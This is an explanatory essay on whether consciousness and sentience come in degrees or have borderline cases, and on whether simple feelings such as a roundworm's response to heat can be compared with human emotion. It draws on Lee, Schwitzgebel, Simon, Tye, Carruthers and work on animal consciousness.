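# Whether feeling is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees, and whether simple feelings can be compared with human emotion

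## What is being asked when someone asks whether feeling comes in degrees?

Some philosophers hold that a creature either feels something or feels nothing, while others hold that feeling comes in degrees, from almost nothing in the simplest animals to the emotions of human beings. The dispute also matters to biologists and ethicists, because it affects how they think about insects, worms and other animals with very small nervous systems. It raises a problem of measurement as well, since even if a very simple animal feels something, it is not obvious that anyone could compare that feeling with a human emotion and say which is greater.

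*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long and one of the most heavily studied animals in biology. Mohammadi, Rodgers and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at the head of a crawling worm for 133 milliseconds, and the worm backed up, made a sharp turn and crawled off in another direction (*Behavioral response of Caenorhabditis elegans to localized thermal stimuli*, 2013). A rise of less than one degree Celsius could trigger this response if the temperature climbed fast enough. When the pulse was stronger, the worm reacted sooner and crawled off more directly away from the heat.

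The person is a woman whose brother died last month. She thinks of him when she passes his street, she dreads his birthday, and she wonders whether she should have called him more often. Some mornings she can hardly get out of bed.

Most people would say that the worm feels less than the woman does, but they could mean several things. They might mean that the worm feels nothing at all, or that its feelings are weaker, briefer, or made up of fewer parts. They might also mean that the worm is conscious to a lesser degree than the woman. Some people mean only that they cannot tell whether the worm feels anything.

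### The basic terms

*Phenomenal consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be a system or to be in a state. In *The Light & the Room*, the philosopher Andrew Lee notes that it feels a certain way to see the page, hear nearby sounds and think one's thoughts, whereas there is nothing it is like to be a rock. Lee distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from being awake, responding to one's surroundings and being aware of oneself. A dreaming person is not awake and a paralysed person may not respond, yet there can still be something it is like to be either. The worm's retreat from the laser shows that it responds to its surroundings, but not whether the heat feels like anything to it.

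*Sentience* is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, but not all authors use the word this way. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, distinguishes three uses: consciousness of any kind, good and bad feeling in particular, and the ability to sense and react, with or without consciousness. A worm that flees heat is sentient in the third sense, but this doesn't show that it is sentient in either of the others. Chalmers also imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. If such beings are possible, they are conscious without being sentient in the second sense.

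The *valence* of an experience is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. The woman's grief has negative valence, though a fond memory in the middle of it may be pleasant. If the laser pulse feels like anything to the worm, the natural guess is that it feels bad. Many ordinary human experiences, such as looking at a grey wall, seem to have hardly any valence.

*Intensity* is how strongly good or bad an experience feels. The woman's grief is more intense on some mornings than on others. A worm escapes more quickly from a hotter pulse, but the strength of a response is not by itself a measure of intensity. *Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons* (Thapliyal, Gopinath and Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment in which worms received four-second pulses of heat that warmed the surface of the plate by two to eight degrees. Worms that had gone an hour without food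 still backed away readily from the stronger pulses. Those that had gone six hours without food backed away hardly more often than unheated worms. Heat may feel less bad to a starving worm. It may feel just as bad while hunger holds back the retreat, or it may never have felt like anything. The strength of the response comes in degrees whichever of these is true.

*Emotional complexity* is a separate matter, covering how many distinct emotions a system can have and how much they involve, such as objects, memory, anticipation and a sense of self. The woman's grief involves all of these. It is about her brother, it includes memories of their childhood and anticipation of his birthday, and part of it concerns what kind of sister she was. Complexity and intensity can vary independently in the same person. A scalded hand hurts intensely but involves very little, while a passing wistfulness at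 an old song can involve a great deal and hardly hurt. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman insensitive to pain, who has little or no experience of suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness but has plenty of good experiences. The claim that the worm feels less than the grieving woman may therefore be true of complexity, but that doesn't settle whether it is true of intensity.

### Lee's three questions

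In 2020 the journal *Animal Sentience* published an article in which Mikhalevich and Powell (2020), in *Minds without spines*, argued that the existing evidence does not justify leaving insects and other arthropods out of moral consideration. In passing they asked whether sentience is a discrete or a continuous property. Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, replied that their remarks ran three questions together. (Lee follows the journal's custom and uses "sentience" for any phenomenal consciousness, pleasant, unpleasant or neutral.)

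Lee first asks whether sentience is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. If it works like an ordinary light switch, each creature is either sentient or not, and no sentient creature is more sentient than another. If it works like a dimmer, some creatures are more sentient than others.

Whether sentience comes in degrees is a different question from whether it is discrete or continuous. Lee shows this by imagining two dimmers, one that slides smoothly through every level of brightness and one that has ten fixed settings. Both allow degrees of brightness, but only the smooth one is continuous. Similarly, if consciousness increased by one fixed step with each new brain structure, it would come in degrees but still be discrete. The question of continuity therefore arises only once we accept that sentience comes in degrees.

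Another question is whether the concept of sentience is sharp or vague. A concept is vague if it has *borderline cases*, in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that the property is present. Lee compares "tall" with "scientist", which are both vague. Some people of middling height are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and a retired engineer who publishes a paper on beetles every few years may be neither clearly a scientist nor clearly not one. But one person can be taller than another, whereas nobody is "more scientist" than anybody else, so vagueness can occur without degrees.

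To call the worm a borderline case is to claim that no fact settles whether it feels. People easily mistake weaker claims for this one. One is that we can't tell whether something is conscious. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee gives the example of coma patients, whose doctors may be unsure whether they are conscious even though there is a fact of the matter that the doctors cannot reach. Another is that a feeling is very faint, but a faint feeling is still a feeling, just as a light on its lowest setting is still on. A third is that an experience is of something indistinct. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) mentions picturing a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. The number is unsettled in the image, but the person is definitely having an experience.

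### Why "either it feels or it does not" leaves room for more and less

Degrees and vagueness can combine in four ways. The table gives an example of each. Lee uses the first, mass, in *The Light & the Room*.

| | Comes in degrees | Does not come in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Always determinate whether a thing has it** | Mass | Being a quark |
| **Sometimes indeterminate whether a thing has it** | Warmth | Being a tree |

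A particle is either a quark or not, and no quark is more of a quark than another. Some large shrubs are borderline trees, but a tall oak is not more of a tree than a short one. Warmth has both borderline cases and degrees. Bathwater that has been cooling for a while may be neither clearly warm nor clearly not warm, but it is still warmer than it will be in ten minutes.

Mass is the example most relevant to disputes about feeling. Everything either has mass or has none, with nothing in between, but a boulder has more mass than a pebble. If consciousness is like mass, then every creature either feels or does not, and some that feel are more conscious than others. Feeling would then be all-or-nothing and also come in degrees, although people usually treat those claims as incompatible.

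Writers on the subject often claim both that a mental state is definitely either conscious or not, and that consciousness has no degrees. In The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes phenomenal consciousness as all-or-nothing. On his account, any mental state either is phenomenally conscious or is not, and talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness makes no sense. He grants that wakefulness and perception come in degrees, since a person under an anaesthetic can be only partly awake and someone looking into mist at twilight may only just make out a shape, but it is still definitely like something to be partly awake. That example concerns whether a state is definitely conscious. Anyone who also claims that phenomenal consciousness has no degrees needs a further reason, because an object's mass is definite too, yet mass comes in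 degrees.

Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, hold that "conscious" sometimes works as a "minimal-standard" gradable adjective, like "wet". A towel with any water on it counts as wet to some extent, and one towel can be wetter than another. If "conscious" works the same way, it makes grammatical sense to say that a worm is slightly conscious. But grammar alone cannot show whether consciousness itself comes in degrees.

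### Features of an experience and consciousness itself

Much about an experience comes in degrees. Lee's 2020 commentary lists intensity, duration, complexity and precision, along with the number of different experiences a creature can have and how available information about an experience is to the rest of its thinking. The woman's grief may exceed anything in the worm in most of these respects. It has lasted a month and affects what she remembers, plans and says, while the worm's escape takes seconds.

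None of this shows that she is more conscious than the worm. Lee compares consciousness with being a tree. Trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, but none is more of a tree than another. Consciousness could likewise have many features that come in degrees without itself coming in degrees. Powell and Mikhalevich (2020) take up this distinction in *Affective sentience and moral protection*, their reply to commentators. They had suggested that sentience is continuously distributed in nature, and in the reply they explain that its content can vary in degree and type while sentience itself is binary, "like pregnancy". A woman in her eighth month is further along than a woman in her second, but she is not more pregnant. They also quote a remark by Tim Bayne and colleagues that "to be conscious of more is not to be more conscious".

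IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, an essay by the philosopher William Lycan, describes a kind of consciousness that consists in perceiving the world. An animal has more of this consciousness if it takes in more information per second, draws finer distinctions or has a greater variety of senses. By that definition, a human clearly has more than a worm. But how much of the world an animal perceives is a different question from whether feeling itself comes in degrees.

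In a later essay, Lee keeps these apart by noting that people who say "the lights are on inside" may be thinking of the light or of the room it illuminates. Lee uses "the light" to mean whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, and "the lit room" to mean the particular way it feels. The grieving woman's room is crowded and the worm's, if it has one, is presumably almost bare, but the two lights might still be equally bright. The question of whether consciousness itself comes in degrees is about the brightness of the light, and a sound answer would need some account of what the light is. In 2020, Lee advised speaking directly about intensity, duration or complexity and avoiding the phrase "degrees of sentience" until someone has made its meaning clearer.

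### Comparison is a separate question

Suppose the worm does feel something, and a pulse of eight degrees feels worse to it than a pulse of two. The woman's grief is also worse on some days than on others. Someone who knew all the facts could then rank the worm's bad moments by how bad they feel, and rank the woman's bad days the same way. It would not follow that the worm's moments and the woman's days could be ranked against each other.

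Length and area both come in degrees, and both are sharp and continuous, but they have no common scale. One rope can be longer than another and one field larger than another, but there is no answer to whether the rope is longer than the field is large, because metres and square metres measure different things. Philosophers call such quantities incommensurable, although the word has several senses, some of which allow certain comparisons. The worm's feeling and the woman's might be related in the way a length is to an area. They might equally be like the width of a hair and the length of a motorway, which differ enormously but share a scale.

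There may also be properties by which some pairs of things can be ranked but others can't. Lee counts athleticism among the properties that vary in several respects and yet come in degrees. An Olympic decathlete is more athletic than someone who never exercises, but there may be no fact about whether a champion sprinter is more athletic than a champion weightlifter. If feeling is like athleticism, a comparison could make sense for some pairs of creatures but not for others.

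People can compare feelings without first deciding whether consciousness itself comes in degrees. Someone who believes consciousness is all-or-nothing can still say that a burn hurts more than a scratch, because that is a comparison of intensity. Whether the same comparison can be made between a worm and a human depends on whether the badness of heat for the worm and the badness of grief for the human are amounts of the same thing.

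## Is there a sharp line between systems that feel and systems that do not?

A roundworm that backs away from a laser may feel something or nothing. If there is a sharp line between systems that feel and systems that do not, one of these is definitely true, even if nobody ever finds out which. Otherwise, the worm might be a borderline case, with neither answer definitely right. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness of any kind, not only good and bad feeling.

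### The argument from the dim light

Many people who believe in a sharp line compare consciousness to a light. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2016) argues that even a dim light is on, so a creature is conscious unless it is completely dark inside. Simon accepts that words for particular experiences are vague. Someone may have a sensation that is neither clearly a pain nor clearly a tickle, but they are definitely having a sensation.

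It also seems impossible to imagine a borderline case. In a blog post, *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Eric Schwitzgebel says that if a garden snail were such a case, there would be "kind of something it's like" to be the snail. Schwitzgebel believes such cases exist, but in *Borderline consciousness* he grants that they are very hard to picture. We can imagine the snail having a slight experience or none at all, but anything we try to imagine in between turns out to be an experience already. The same thing happens when we imagine waking up, since even a groggy state feels like something.

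Michael Tye once described a tone that slowly fades into silence as a borderline case of experience. He has since withdrawn the example, arguing that a listener who no longer hears the tone hears silence instead, which is also an experience.

### Antony's and Simon's arguments

A failure to imagine something may only show the limits of imagination. Two philosophers have therefore tried to build a stronger argument on what it takes for a concept or a word to be vague. Michael Antony gives one in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008). As Schwitzgebel reconstructs it, the argument has four steps:

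1. Anyone who fully grasps a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases.
2. To conceive of the borderline cases, a person must be able to picture a series in which some part or property changes little by little, from things that clearly fall outside the concept to things that clearly fall under it. For "bald", the amount of hair does this.
3. Nothing does this for "conscious state". Having a point of view will not serve, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Having a certain brain structure will not serve either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness leaves open whether consciousness is physical.
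4. So nobody can conceive of borderline cases in the way that a vague concept requires, and the concept is sharp.

Antony then extends the conclusion from conscious states to conscious creatures. Simon agrees with the conclusion but not with Antony's argument for it. Someone might think that conscious beings must, by definition, function in complex ways. Complexity varies gradually, so it could play the same role for "conscious being" that the amount of hair plays for "bald", and the third step would then fail.

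Simon's own argument relies on zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experience at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whenever something is a borderline case of a word, some description of it shows a competent speaker why. Among ordinary European men, "five foot ten" shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall". The bare statement that he is a borderline case does not count, because it gives no reason. Simon calls this the Positive Characterization Thesis.
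2. Zombies are conceivable. This means that nobody could deduce from the physical facts alone, however complete, that a creature is not a zombie.
3. Suppose that a physical description did show why some creature was borderline conscious. A competent speaker could then deduce that the creature was not definitely a zombie, which contradicts the second step. So no description of neurons, behaviour or information processing can show that a creature is a borderline case.
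4. Descriptions that mention experience fail as well.
5. So "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

For the fourth step, Simon considers possible borderline cases of feeling. One is a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing, where it is vague which. This doesn't solve the problem, because we would then need a borderline case of pain that is not some other feeling. Others are a person falling asleep and a person straining to hear quieter and quieter sounds. In these two cases, experience could still stop at an exact moment, even if the person can't tell when.

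Simon admits that he has no general principle ruling out every description of this sort, and he leaves room for one in words that nobody has invented yet. In particular, he makes an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only how matter is arranged and behaves, while consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself. If that view is right, people who understood the inner nature of matter might see why some creature is a borderline case. The argument therefore rules out borderline cases only for someone who accepts that zombies are conceivable, rejects Russellian monism and agrees that every borderline case has a description of the required kind.

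### Four possible answers

Schwitzgebel asks which systems are conscious. He sets out a quadrilemma, four options that cover every possibility: nothing is conscious (eliminativism), everything is conscious (panpsychism), there is a sharp line (saltation, from the Latin for a leap), or there are borderline cases (indeterminacy).

Imagine a row of a million creatures. In creature 1, a signal from the skin reaches only the nearest muscle. In creature 1,000,000, whose brain works like a human brain, the same signal can reach memory, planning and speech. Each creature differs from the one before it by one tiny change, which lets information spread very slightly further through its brain. Suppose also that consciousness depends on how far information spreads, if it depends on anything. The four answers then describe the row like this:

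| | Creature 1 | The creatures in between | Creature 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eliminativism** | Not conscious | None is conscious | Not conscious |
| **Panpsychism** | Conscious | All are conscious | Conscious |
| **Saltation** | Not conscious | At one point in the row, a creature that is not conscious stands next to one that is | Conscious |
| **Indeterminacy** | Not conscious | Over some stretch of the row, creatures are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not | Conscious |

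Each answer has a consequence that is hard to accept. An eliminativist must deny that creature 1,000,000 is conscious, even when it has a toothache. A panpsychist must say that there is something it is like to be creature 1, and also an electron. Someone who believes in saltation must hold that, say, creature 412,306 feels nothing while creature 412,307 definitely feels something, although their brains are almost identical. Someone who believes in indeterminacy must make sense of a stretch of creatures for which the question has no definite answer. If that stretch began and ended at exact creatures, the row would contain two sharp lines instead of one. The usual reply is that "borderline" is itself vague, so the stretch has no exact beginning or end.

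Some philosophers of language think that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know, so that a single hair makes the difference between being bald and not. They would put a hidden line in any series of gradually changing cases. Schwitzgebel suggests that they restate the question as whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "in the lowest orbital". There are many shades between green and blue, whereas an electron in a hydrogen atom is either in its lowest orbital or not, with nothing in between.

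### Why panpsychism and eliminativism do not avoid the choice

Panpsychism and eliminativism both seem to remove the need for a line, since all creatures feel according to the first and none do according to the second. Schwitzgebel argues that most versions of both views still face the problem.

A panpsychist who thinks that electrons are conscious has to decide whether every combination of particles, from a pair of electrons to a widely scattered collection, is also a conscious system with an experience of its own. If so, each particle in a person's body belongs to so many conscious systems that their number has roughly 10^79 digits. Most panpsychists would prefer to say that only some combinations form a conscious whole. They then have to say where in the row of creatures a creature's particles begin to form such a whole, and whether that boundary is sharp.

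Eliminativists have a similar problem. They usually reject consciousness because they think the concept carries false assumptions, such as that consciousness is immaterial or that people can't be wrong about their own. But they can accept that a person with toothache differs in some way from a stone. Schwitzgebel uses "quasi-consciousness" for whatever natural property is present in the cases other philosophers call conscious and absent in the cases they call unconscious. Some creatures in the row have this property and some lack it, so eliminativists still have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

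This reply to eliminativism is more convincing if eliminativists and ordinary materialists disagree mainly about words. Brown and Papineau defend a similar view in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*. Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists and many physicalists accept that it does, but both groups believe that everything concrete consists of fundamental physical things. Brown and Papineau conclude that there is no fact of the matter about which group is right.

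### The argument from a gradual basis

Schwitzgebel argues against the sharp line, one of the two remaining options. People classify one another as bald or not bald, but baldness depends on the amount of hair, which varies gradually, and no single hair marks a natural boundary. If consciousness also depends on something that varies gradually, we should expect it to have borderline cases too.

Most scientific theories of consciousness make it depend on something that comes in degrees. According to Daniel Dennett's "fame in the brain" theory, a mental state is conscious if enough other processes, such as memory, speech and planning, can use its results. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to the sharing of information across the brain. Even snails and jellyfish use nerve signals to coordinate whole-body movements, and the theory sets no minimum for how much sharing is enough. Other researchers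 look for certain kinds of learning, such as the ability to connect two events separated by a short gap, but learning can be more or less flexible, and memories vary in how long they last. Schwitzgebel finds that theories based on attention, on feedback between brain areas and on a creature's representation of itself also depend on things that come in degrees.

The argument assumes that consciousness depends on natural processes of this sort. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that anyone who is certain that consciousness is sharp can instead conclude that these theories are wrong. Antony argued in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of consciousness is both sharp and correct, then the common theories that identify or correlate consciousness with complex physical or functional properties are false.

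Some dualists have reason to think the line is sharp. Michael Ryan Perkins argues in a dissertation on vagueness and the mind that strong versions of dualism rule out borderline consciousness. *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* (Goff 2014) similarly concerns property dualists, who believe that conscious properties are over and above physical ones. Goff argues that if they also think vagueness belongs to language and not to the world, they must deny that it is ever vague whether a thing is conscious. As the chapter's title indicates, Goff thinks this leads them to panpsychism.

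### Could consciousness switch on suddenly?

A materialist might still defend a sharp line, because gradual change can have a sudden effect, as when cooling water freezes. Perhaps information spreads a little further through each successive brain in the row, and consciousness suddenly appears at creature 412,307. Schwitzgebel calls this the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View.

But freezing and snapping take time. At a small enough scale, the beam is partly broken for a moment. Changes in brains also take time, so an instant switch from not feeling to feeling would have to be sharper than the brain processes that produce it.

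Schwitzgebel's main objection to a sharp line is that if consciousness switched on suddenly, we would expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change at the same moment. Many properties of water change together in this way when it freezes. Waking up is a little like that, but people are often conscious before they wake, because they dream. The start of REM sleep, the stage richest in dreams, doesn't mark the boundary either, since people report dreams from other stages. Under general anaesthesia there seem to be intermediate states, in which some brain networks change before others. Animal species do not fall into two groups with a wide gap between their abilities, and nobody has found a moment in fetal development when everything changes together.

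A defender of a sharp line could reply that consciousness switches on while almost nothing else changes. But this would separate consciousness from the processes meant to explain it and from the evidence researchers use to detect it. It would also make consciousness nearly useless, since a creature that gained it would think and act almost exactly as before.

As Schwitzgebel accepts, these observations do not rule out a hidden instant at which experience begins, and sudden changes in brain activity may well be typical when people become aware of something. But the claim that there is a sharp line has to hold for every creature and every transition, so one gradual case would disprove it.

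The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey holds that sentience appeared all at once in evolution. If so, real animals might be divided much more cleanly than the imaginary row, with few or no borderline species alive today. But a change that is sudden in evolutionary terms can still take many generations, and some animals in those generations might have been borderline cases. Each member of the first sentient species would also have grown from a single cell, so the same question would arise about its development.

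### Could consciousness begin with a tiny amount?

The Luminous Penny View, as Schwitzgebel calls it, keeps the sharp line without expecting a dramatic change. Someone with one penny is hardly richer than someone with nothing, but definitely has some money. Similarly, creature 412,307 might have a single speck of experience. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a field of vision that shrinks to a small grey dot, which then disappears. This view fits the comparison with a light better than the phase transition does, because the dimmest possible light is definitely on but almost indistinguishable from darkness.

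It is hard to find a creature that would have only the smallest possible amount of experience. A lizard sees its surroundings in some detail, so if it is conscious at all, it would be strange for its whole experience to consist of one grey dot, or of a bare thought such as "here, now". The same problem arises for ants and snails, which also have fairly rich senses. A defender of a sharp line who keeps looking for a simple enough creature will end up with something like a thermostat, which registers only "too cold" or "okay", and attributing experience to something that simple is close to panpsychism. Otherwise, the defender must accept that an animal with complex senses has almost no experience.

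Such an animal would be odd but not impossible. The human visual system does much processing that nobody experiences, such as turning the pattern of light on the retina into shapes. A lizard might conceivably do nearly all its seeing without experiencing it. A supporter of the Luminous Penny View would still need to explain why the first conscious creature should experience so little of what it can detect. Schwitzgebel adds that the view assumes that complex experiences involve "more" consciousness than simple ones, which some philosophers deny.

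### Does a borderline case have to be imaginable?

If these objections succeed, borderline cases must exist even though we can't imagine them. Schwitzgebel thinks the demand to imagine them is illegitimate. It requires us to know what a borderline state would be like from the inside, but a borderline state is by definition not determinately like anything, so any state that met the demand would not be borderline. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. We would see nobody borderline bald, but we would be wrong to conclude that there were none.

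David Papineau reaches a similar conclusion in a review of Tye's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He uses Thomas Nagel's distinction between imagining a conscious state from the outside and imagining it from the inside. To imagine a state from the inside, we put ourselves into a state that resembles it. If the original state is borderline conscious, the one we put ourselves into should be too, so even a successful attempt would not give us a clear example to inspect. Papineau cites Geoffrey Hall's work on how vagueness in consciousness could prevent anyone from definitely knowing that a case was borderline.

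We can also imagine a borderline case from the outside. Suppose consciousness consists in having representations that are ready to guide action. We can then describe a creature whose representations are only partly ready, and Papineau sees no reason to deny that this counts as conceiving of borderline consciousness. Someone who believes in a sharp line would object that the description leaves out whether the creature feels anything. But this objection works only if feeling is something more than the process described, which materialists deny.

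Antony considered the reply that borderline states might exist but escape introspection, and answered that a failure of introspection does not show that the boundary is vague. Schwitzgebel agrees, because his case for borderline states rests on the gradual basis of consciousness, and he only needs to explain why nobody can imagine them. He can even accept Antony's standard for fully grasping a vague concept and conclude that we do not yet fully grasp the concept of consciousness, just as people in 1500 had poor concepts of gold and planets even though the words referred to real things.

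Goff has argued that attending to one of our own conscious states reveals its essential nature, which would leave little room for ignorance about borderline cases. Schwitzgebel replies that introspection is imperfect and doesn't reveal what consciousness depends on in the brain. Even someone who knew everything about ordinary experiences might know little about borderline ones if those were rare or occurred mainly in other animals.

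Another objection is that all conscious states seem equally far from the boundary. A man with a little hair is closer to being a borderline case of baldness than a man with none, but a faint itch seems just as definitely an experience as a severe pain. Schwitzgebel points out that some vague words are like this. Cars, buses and bicycles are equally clear examples of vehicles, yet a piece of cardboard that a child uses as a sledge may be a borderline case. He also suggests that less vivid states, or states that fewer brain processes can use, might be closer to the boundary, but he prefers not to rest his argument on that.

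### Uncertainty about what the word refers to

Papineau's earlier work, discussed in *Borderline consciousness*, defended a different kind of indeterminacy. For example, a community might have a word for whale oil and later start using a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. Whether the old word applies to the new liquid depends on whether it meant anything with that appearance and use or only a substance that comes from whales, and the community's past use may not settle which it meant.

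Papineau thinks our use of the word "conscious" may not settle which of two properties it refers to. In humans, a certain type of brain state and a certain pattern of functioning always occur together. A silicon copy of a person would have the pattern of functioning without the brain state, so there might be no fact about whether it was conscious. This could be true even if both properties had sharp boundaries.

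Antony, in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), argues that Papineau's argument fails. Schwitzgebel also doubts it, because he thinks pains, sights and thoughts share one obvious property, which "conscious" refers to. Even if Papineau is right, Schwitzgebel's argument still applies, because each property the word might refer to probably has its own borderline cases.

### Tye's change of mind

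Tye defended the view that consciousness has borderline cases for many years. His 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, presents the arguments for and against this view as a paradox. If consciousness is physical, it must be vague, because complex physical properties have blurred boundaries. Yet it seems it can't be vague, because nobody can conceive of a borderline case.

Tye's solution divides consciousness into representation and a basic property he calls consciousness*, which is always either present or absent and belongs to the most elementary particles. A creature's state is conscious if it has consciousness* and represents something, such as a red patch or a damaged foot. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*, quotes Tye's statement that "quarks are conscious* but not conscious". In a comment under Schwitzgebel's post, Tye explains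 that the apparent borderline cases concern what a creature experiences, not whether it has consciousness*.

Tye then has to explain why a human being is conscious and a rock is not, since both are made of the same kinds of particles. He says that consciousness* passes from the particles to a larger state only when that state is a representation "poised" to guide action and thought. A rock has no such states. He compares this to a play whose acts are all elegant, which is elegant as a whole only if the acts fit together in the right way.

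Papineau objects that this brings the vagueness back. Tye admits that it can be vague whether the parts of a brain form a poised representation, and in the row of creatures, representations become poised gradually. If the transfer of consciousness* is all-or-nothing, it must happen at one creature, and nothing about that creature explains why. Tye rejects ordinary materialism because it would have to draw the same kind of arbitrary line.

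In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, P.D. Magnus imagines that some electrons from deep space lack consciousness* and replace the electrons in a person's body a few at a time. Replacing one or two would surely make no difference, but Magnus asks whether replacing 10^23 would. Schwitzgebel can think of replies, such as that a single particle with consciousness* is enough, but he finds them inelegant.

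The paradox has force only if its two sides are about equally strong, and Schwitzgebel argues that they are not. The argument for vagueness is about as strong as ordinary materialism. On the side of sharpness, Tye describes our inability to conceive of borderline cases as only "prima facie evidence" that consciousness is sharp. A materialist who can explain that inability another way does not need to posit a new property of quarks.

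### The comparison with life

Papineau thinks people may abandon the belief in a sharp line, as they abandoned a similar belief about life. In the nineteenth century, many people thought that living things contained a vital force. A thing either had this force or lacked it, so there could be no borderline cases of life. Biologists no longer believe in a vital force, and they accept that viruses are borderline cases. Our confidence that consciousness has a sharp boundary might similarly depend on a half-conscious belief that it is non-physical.

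Tye rejects this comparison. He says people could give up the vital force without absurdity, but a similar change in our concept of consciousness would mean that experience had never existed. Papineau answers that this misdescribes the proposal. We would still believe in experience and give up only the idea that it involves something non-physical, just as biologists gave up the vital force and went on believing in living things.

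Antony also compares consciousness with life, and allows that scientific progress might one day replace our sharp concept of consciousness with a vague one. Simon points out that this could mean either that we start using the word "conscious" for a new concept, or that we discover our current concept was vague all along. Only that discovery would show that Antony and Simon are mistaken about consciousness as we now conceive of it.

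The history of ideas about life shows that a strong conviction about a sharp boundary can disappear. But biologists knew a good deal about what living things do, and could see that a virus does some of it, such as evolving, but needs a host cell to reproduce. Researchers have no comparable agreement about consciousness. Schwitzgebel suggests that an established theory would help. If scientists knew that global workspace theory was true, and roughly how widely a brain must share information to be definitely conscious, they could study creatures that fall somewhat short of that. People might then get used to the idea of borderline consciousness without ever being able to imagine it from the inside.

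## Can one creature be more conscious than another?

Even if scientists knew exactly which creatures feel and which are borderline cases, they could still disagree about whether a human is more conscious than an octopus, or an octopus more conscious than a bee. Doctors already rank human patients somewhat similarly. They place patients with disorders of consciousness on a scale that runs from coma, through states such as deep and light sleep, to ordinary wakefulness.

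*Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, 2016) raised two objections to this way of thinking about sleep, anaesthesia, absence seizures and the disorders that can follow a coma. Both objections also apply to comparisons between animals.

### The objections of Bayne, Hohwy and Owen

One objection is that being conscious is not a matter of degree. Lopez Lopez (2024), in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, sets it out in premises:

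1. Consciousness requires a subjective point of view.
2. Subjective points of view do not come in degrees.
3. So consciousness does not come in degrees.

A person in a busy market is aware of far more than a person lying in a dark, quiet room. But both experience the world from a point of view, and it is hard to see how one could have more of a point of view than the other.

The other objection is that conscious states cannot all be ranked on one scale:

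1. If consciousness came in levels, any two conscious states would either be at the same level or one would be higher.
2. Conscious states differ in several respects, such as how much a person can be aware of and what the person can do with it.
3. One state can be higher in one respect and lower in another, and nothing decides which respect counts for more.
4. So conscious states do not form a single series of levels.

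Someone in a vivid dream may see faces, streets and colours but be unable to answer a question. A patient recovering from a coma may squeeze a hand when asked, while perhaps experiencing very little. The dreamer has richer experience and the patient has more control over behaviour, but it isn't clear what would make either more conscious overall.

A person can accept one objection without the other. According to the point-of-view objection, consciousness doesn't come in degrees. According to the ranking objection, conscious states can be higher or lower in many ways, but these don't add up to one overall level.

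### Carruthers on animals

Peter Carruthers also denies that phenomenal consciousness has degrees, and this leads him to a striking conclusion about animals. In his post on The Brains Blog, he starts from global workspace theory. On his version, a perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts its fine-grained content, such as an exact shade of red, to the systems that handle reporting, reflection and decision-making. In humans, he says, this is all-or-nothing, because brain activity either reaches the threshold for spreading widely or does not. Other species have something more or less like the human workspace, and they resemble us in different respects. His argument then runs:

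1. Some states of animals resemble conscious human states to a greater or lesser extent.
2. Phenomenal consciousness does not come in degrees, so these states cannot be conscious "to some extent".
3. Each of us forms the concept of phenomenal consciousness from our own case, and nothing in that concept fixes how close a resemblance is close enough.
4. So there is no fact of the matter about whether these states are conscious.

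Replying to a reader, Carruthers extends the conclusion to human infants, young children and some adults with brain damage. He doesn't think this matters, because someone who knew exactly how a monkey's mind works and how it compares with a human one would have nothing left to discover about the monkey's mind.

Someone who rejected the second step could take the same facts about brains and conclude that a monkey's perceptions are highly conscious and a honey bee's less so. Carruthers's reason for the step is that even a faint perception definitely feels like something, but this could be true even if faint perceptions are less conscious than clear ones.

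### A profile instead of a ladder

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, apply the ranking objection to animals. If the conscious states of human patients differ in several respects, they argue, we should expect the normal states of different species to do so too, and probably more widely. They suggest giving each species a profile with five respects, which they call dimensions:

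- Perceptual richness is the amount of detail that an animal consciously perceives. It has to be judged separately for each sense, since elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans and less detailed experiences of sight.
- Evaluative richness is how many things affect an animal's good and bad feelings at once, and how small a change can make a difference to them.
- Unity is the extent to which everything an animal experiences at one time belongs to a single perspective.
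- Temporality is the extent to which its experiences form a continuous stream, and whether it can also relive its past and imagine its future.
- Selfhood is awareness of itself as distinct from the world. A simple form is telling its own movements apart from outside events, and a more advanced form is knowing that it is a subject of experiences.

Researchers can study each of these respects by experiment. In one study, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber, and they put up with lower temperatures when the solution was sweeter. This suggests they weigh taste and cold against each other on a common scale. To study unity, researchers teach a pigeon a task using one eye and test it using the other. Pigeons can transfer what they learned when they see the task in the lower front part of their visual field, but nearly all fail to when they see it in the upper front or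 at the sides. In a study of planning, California scrub-jays learned that they always got breakfast in one room and never in another, and they then stored food in the room without breakfast.

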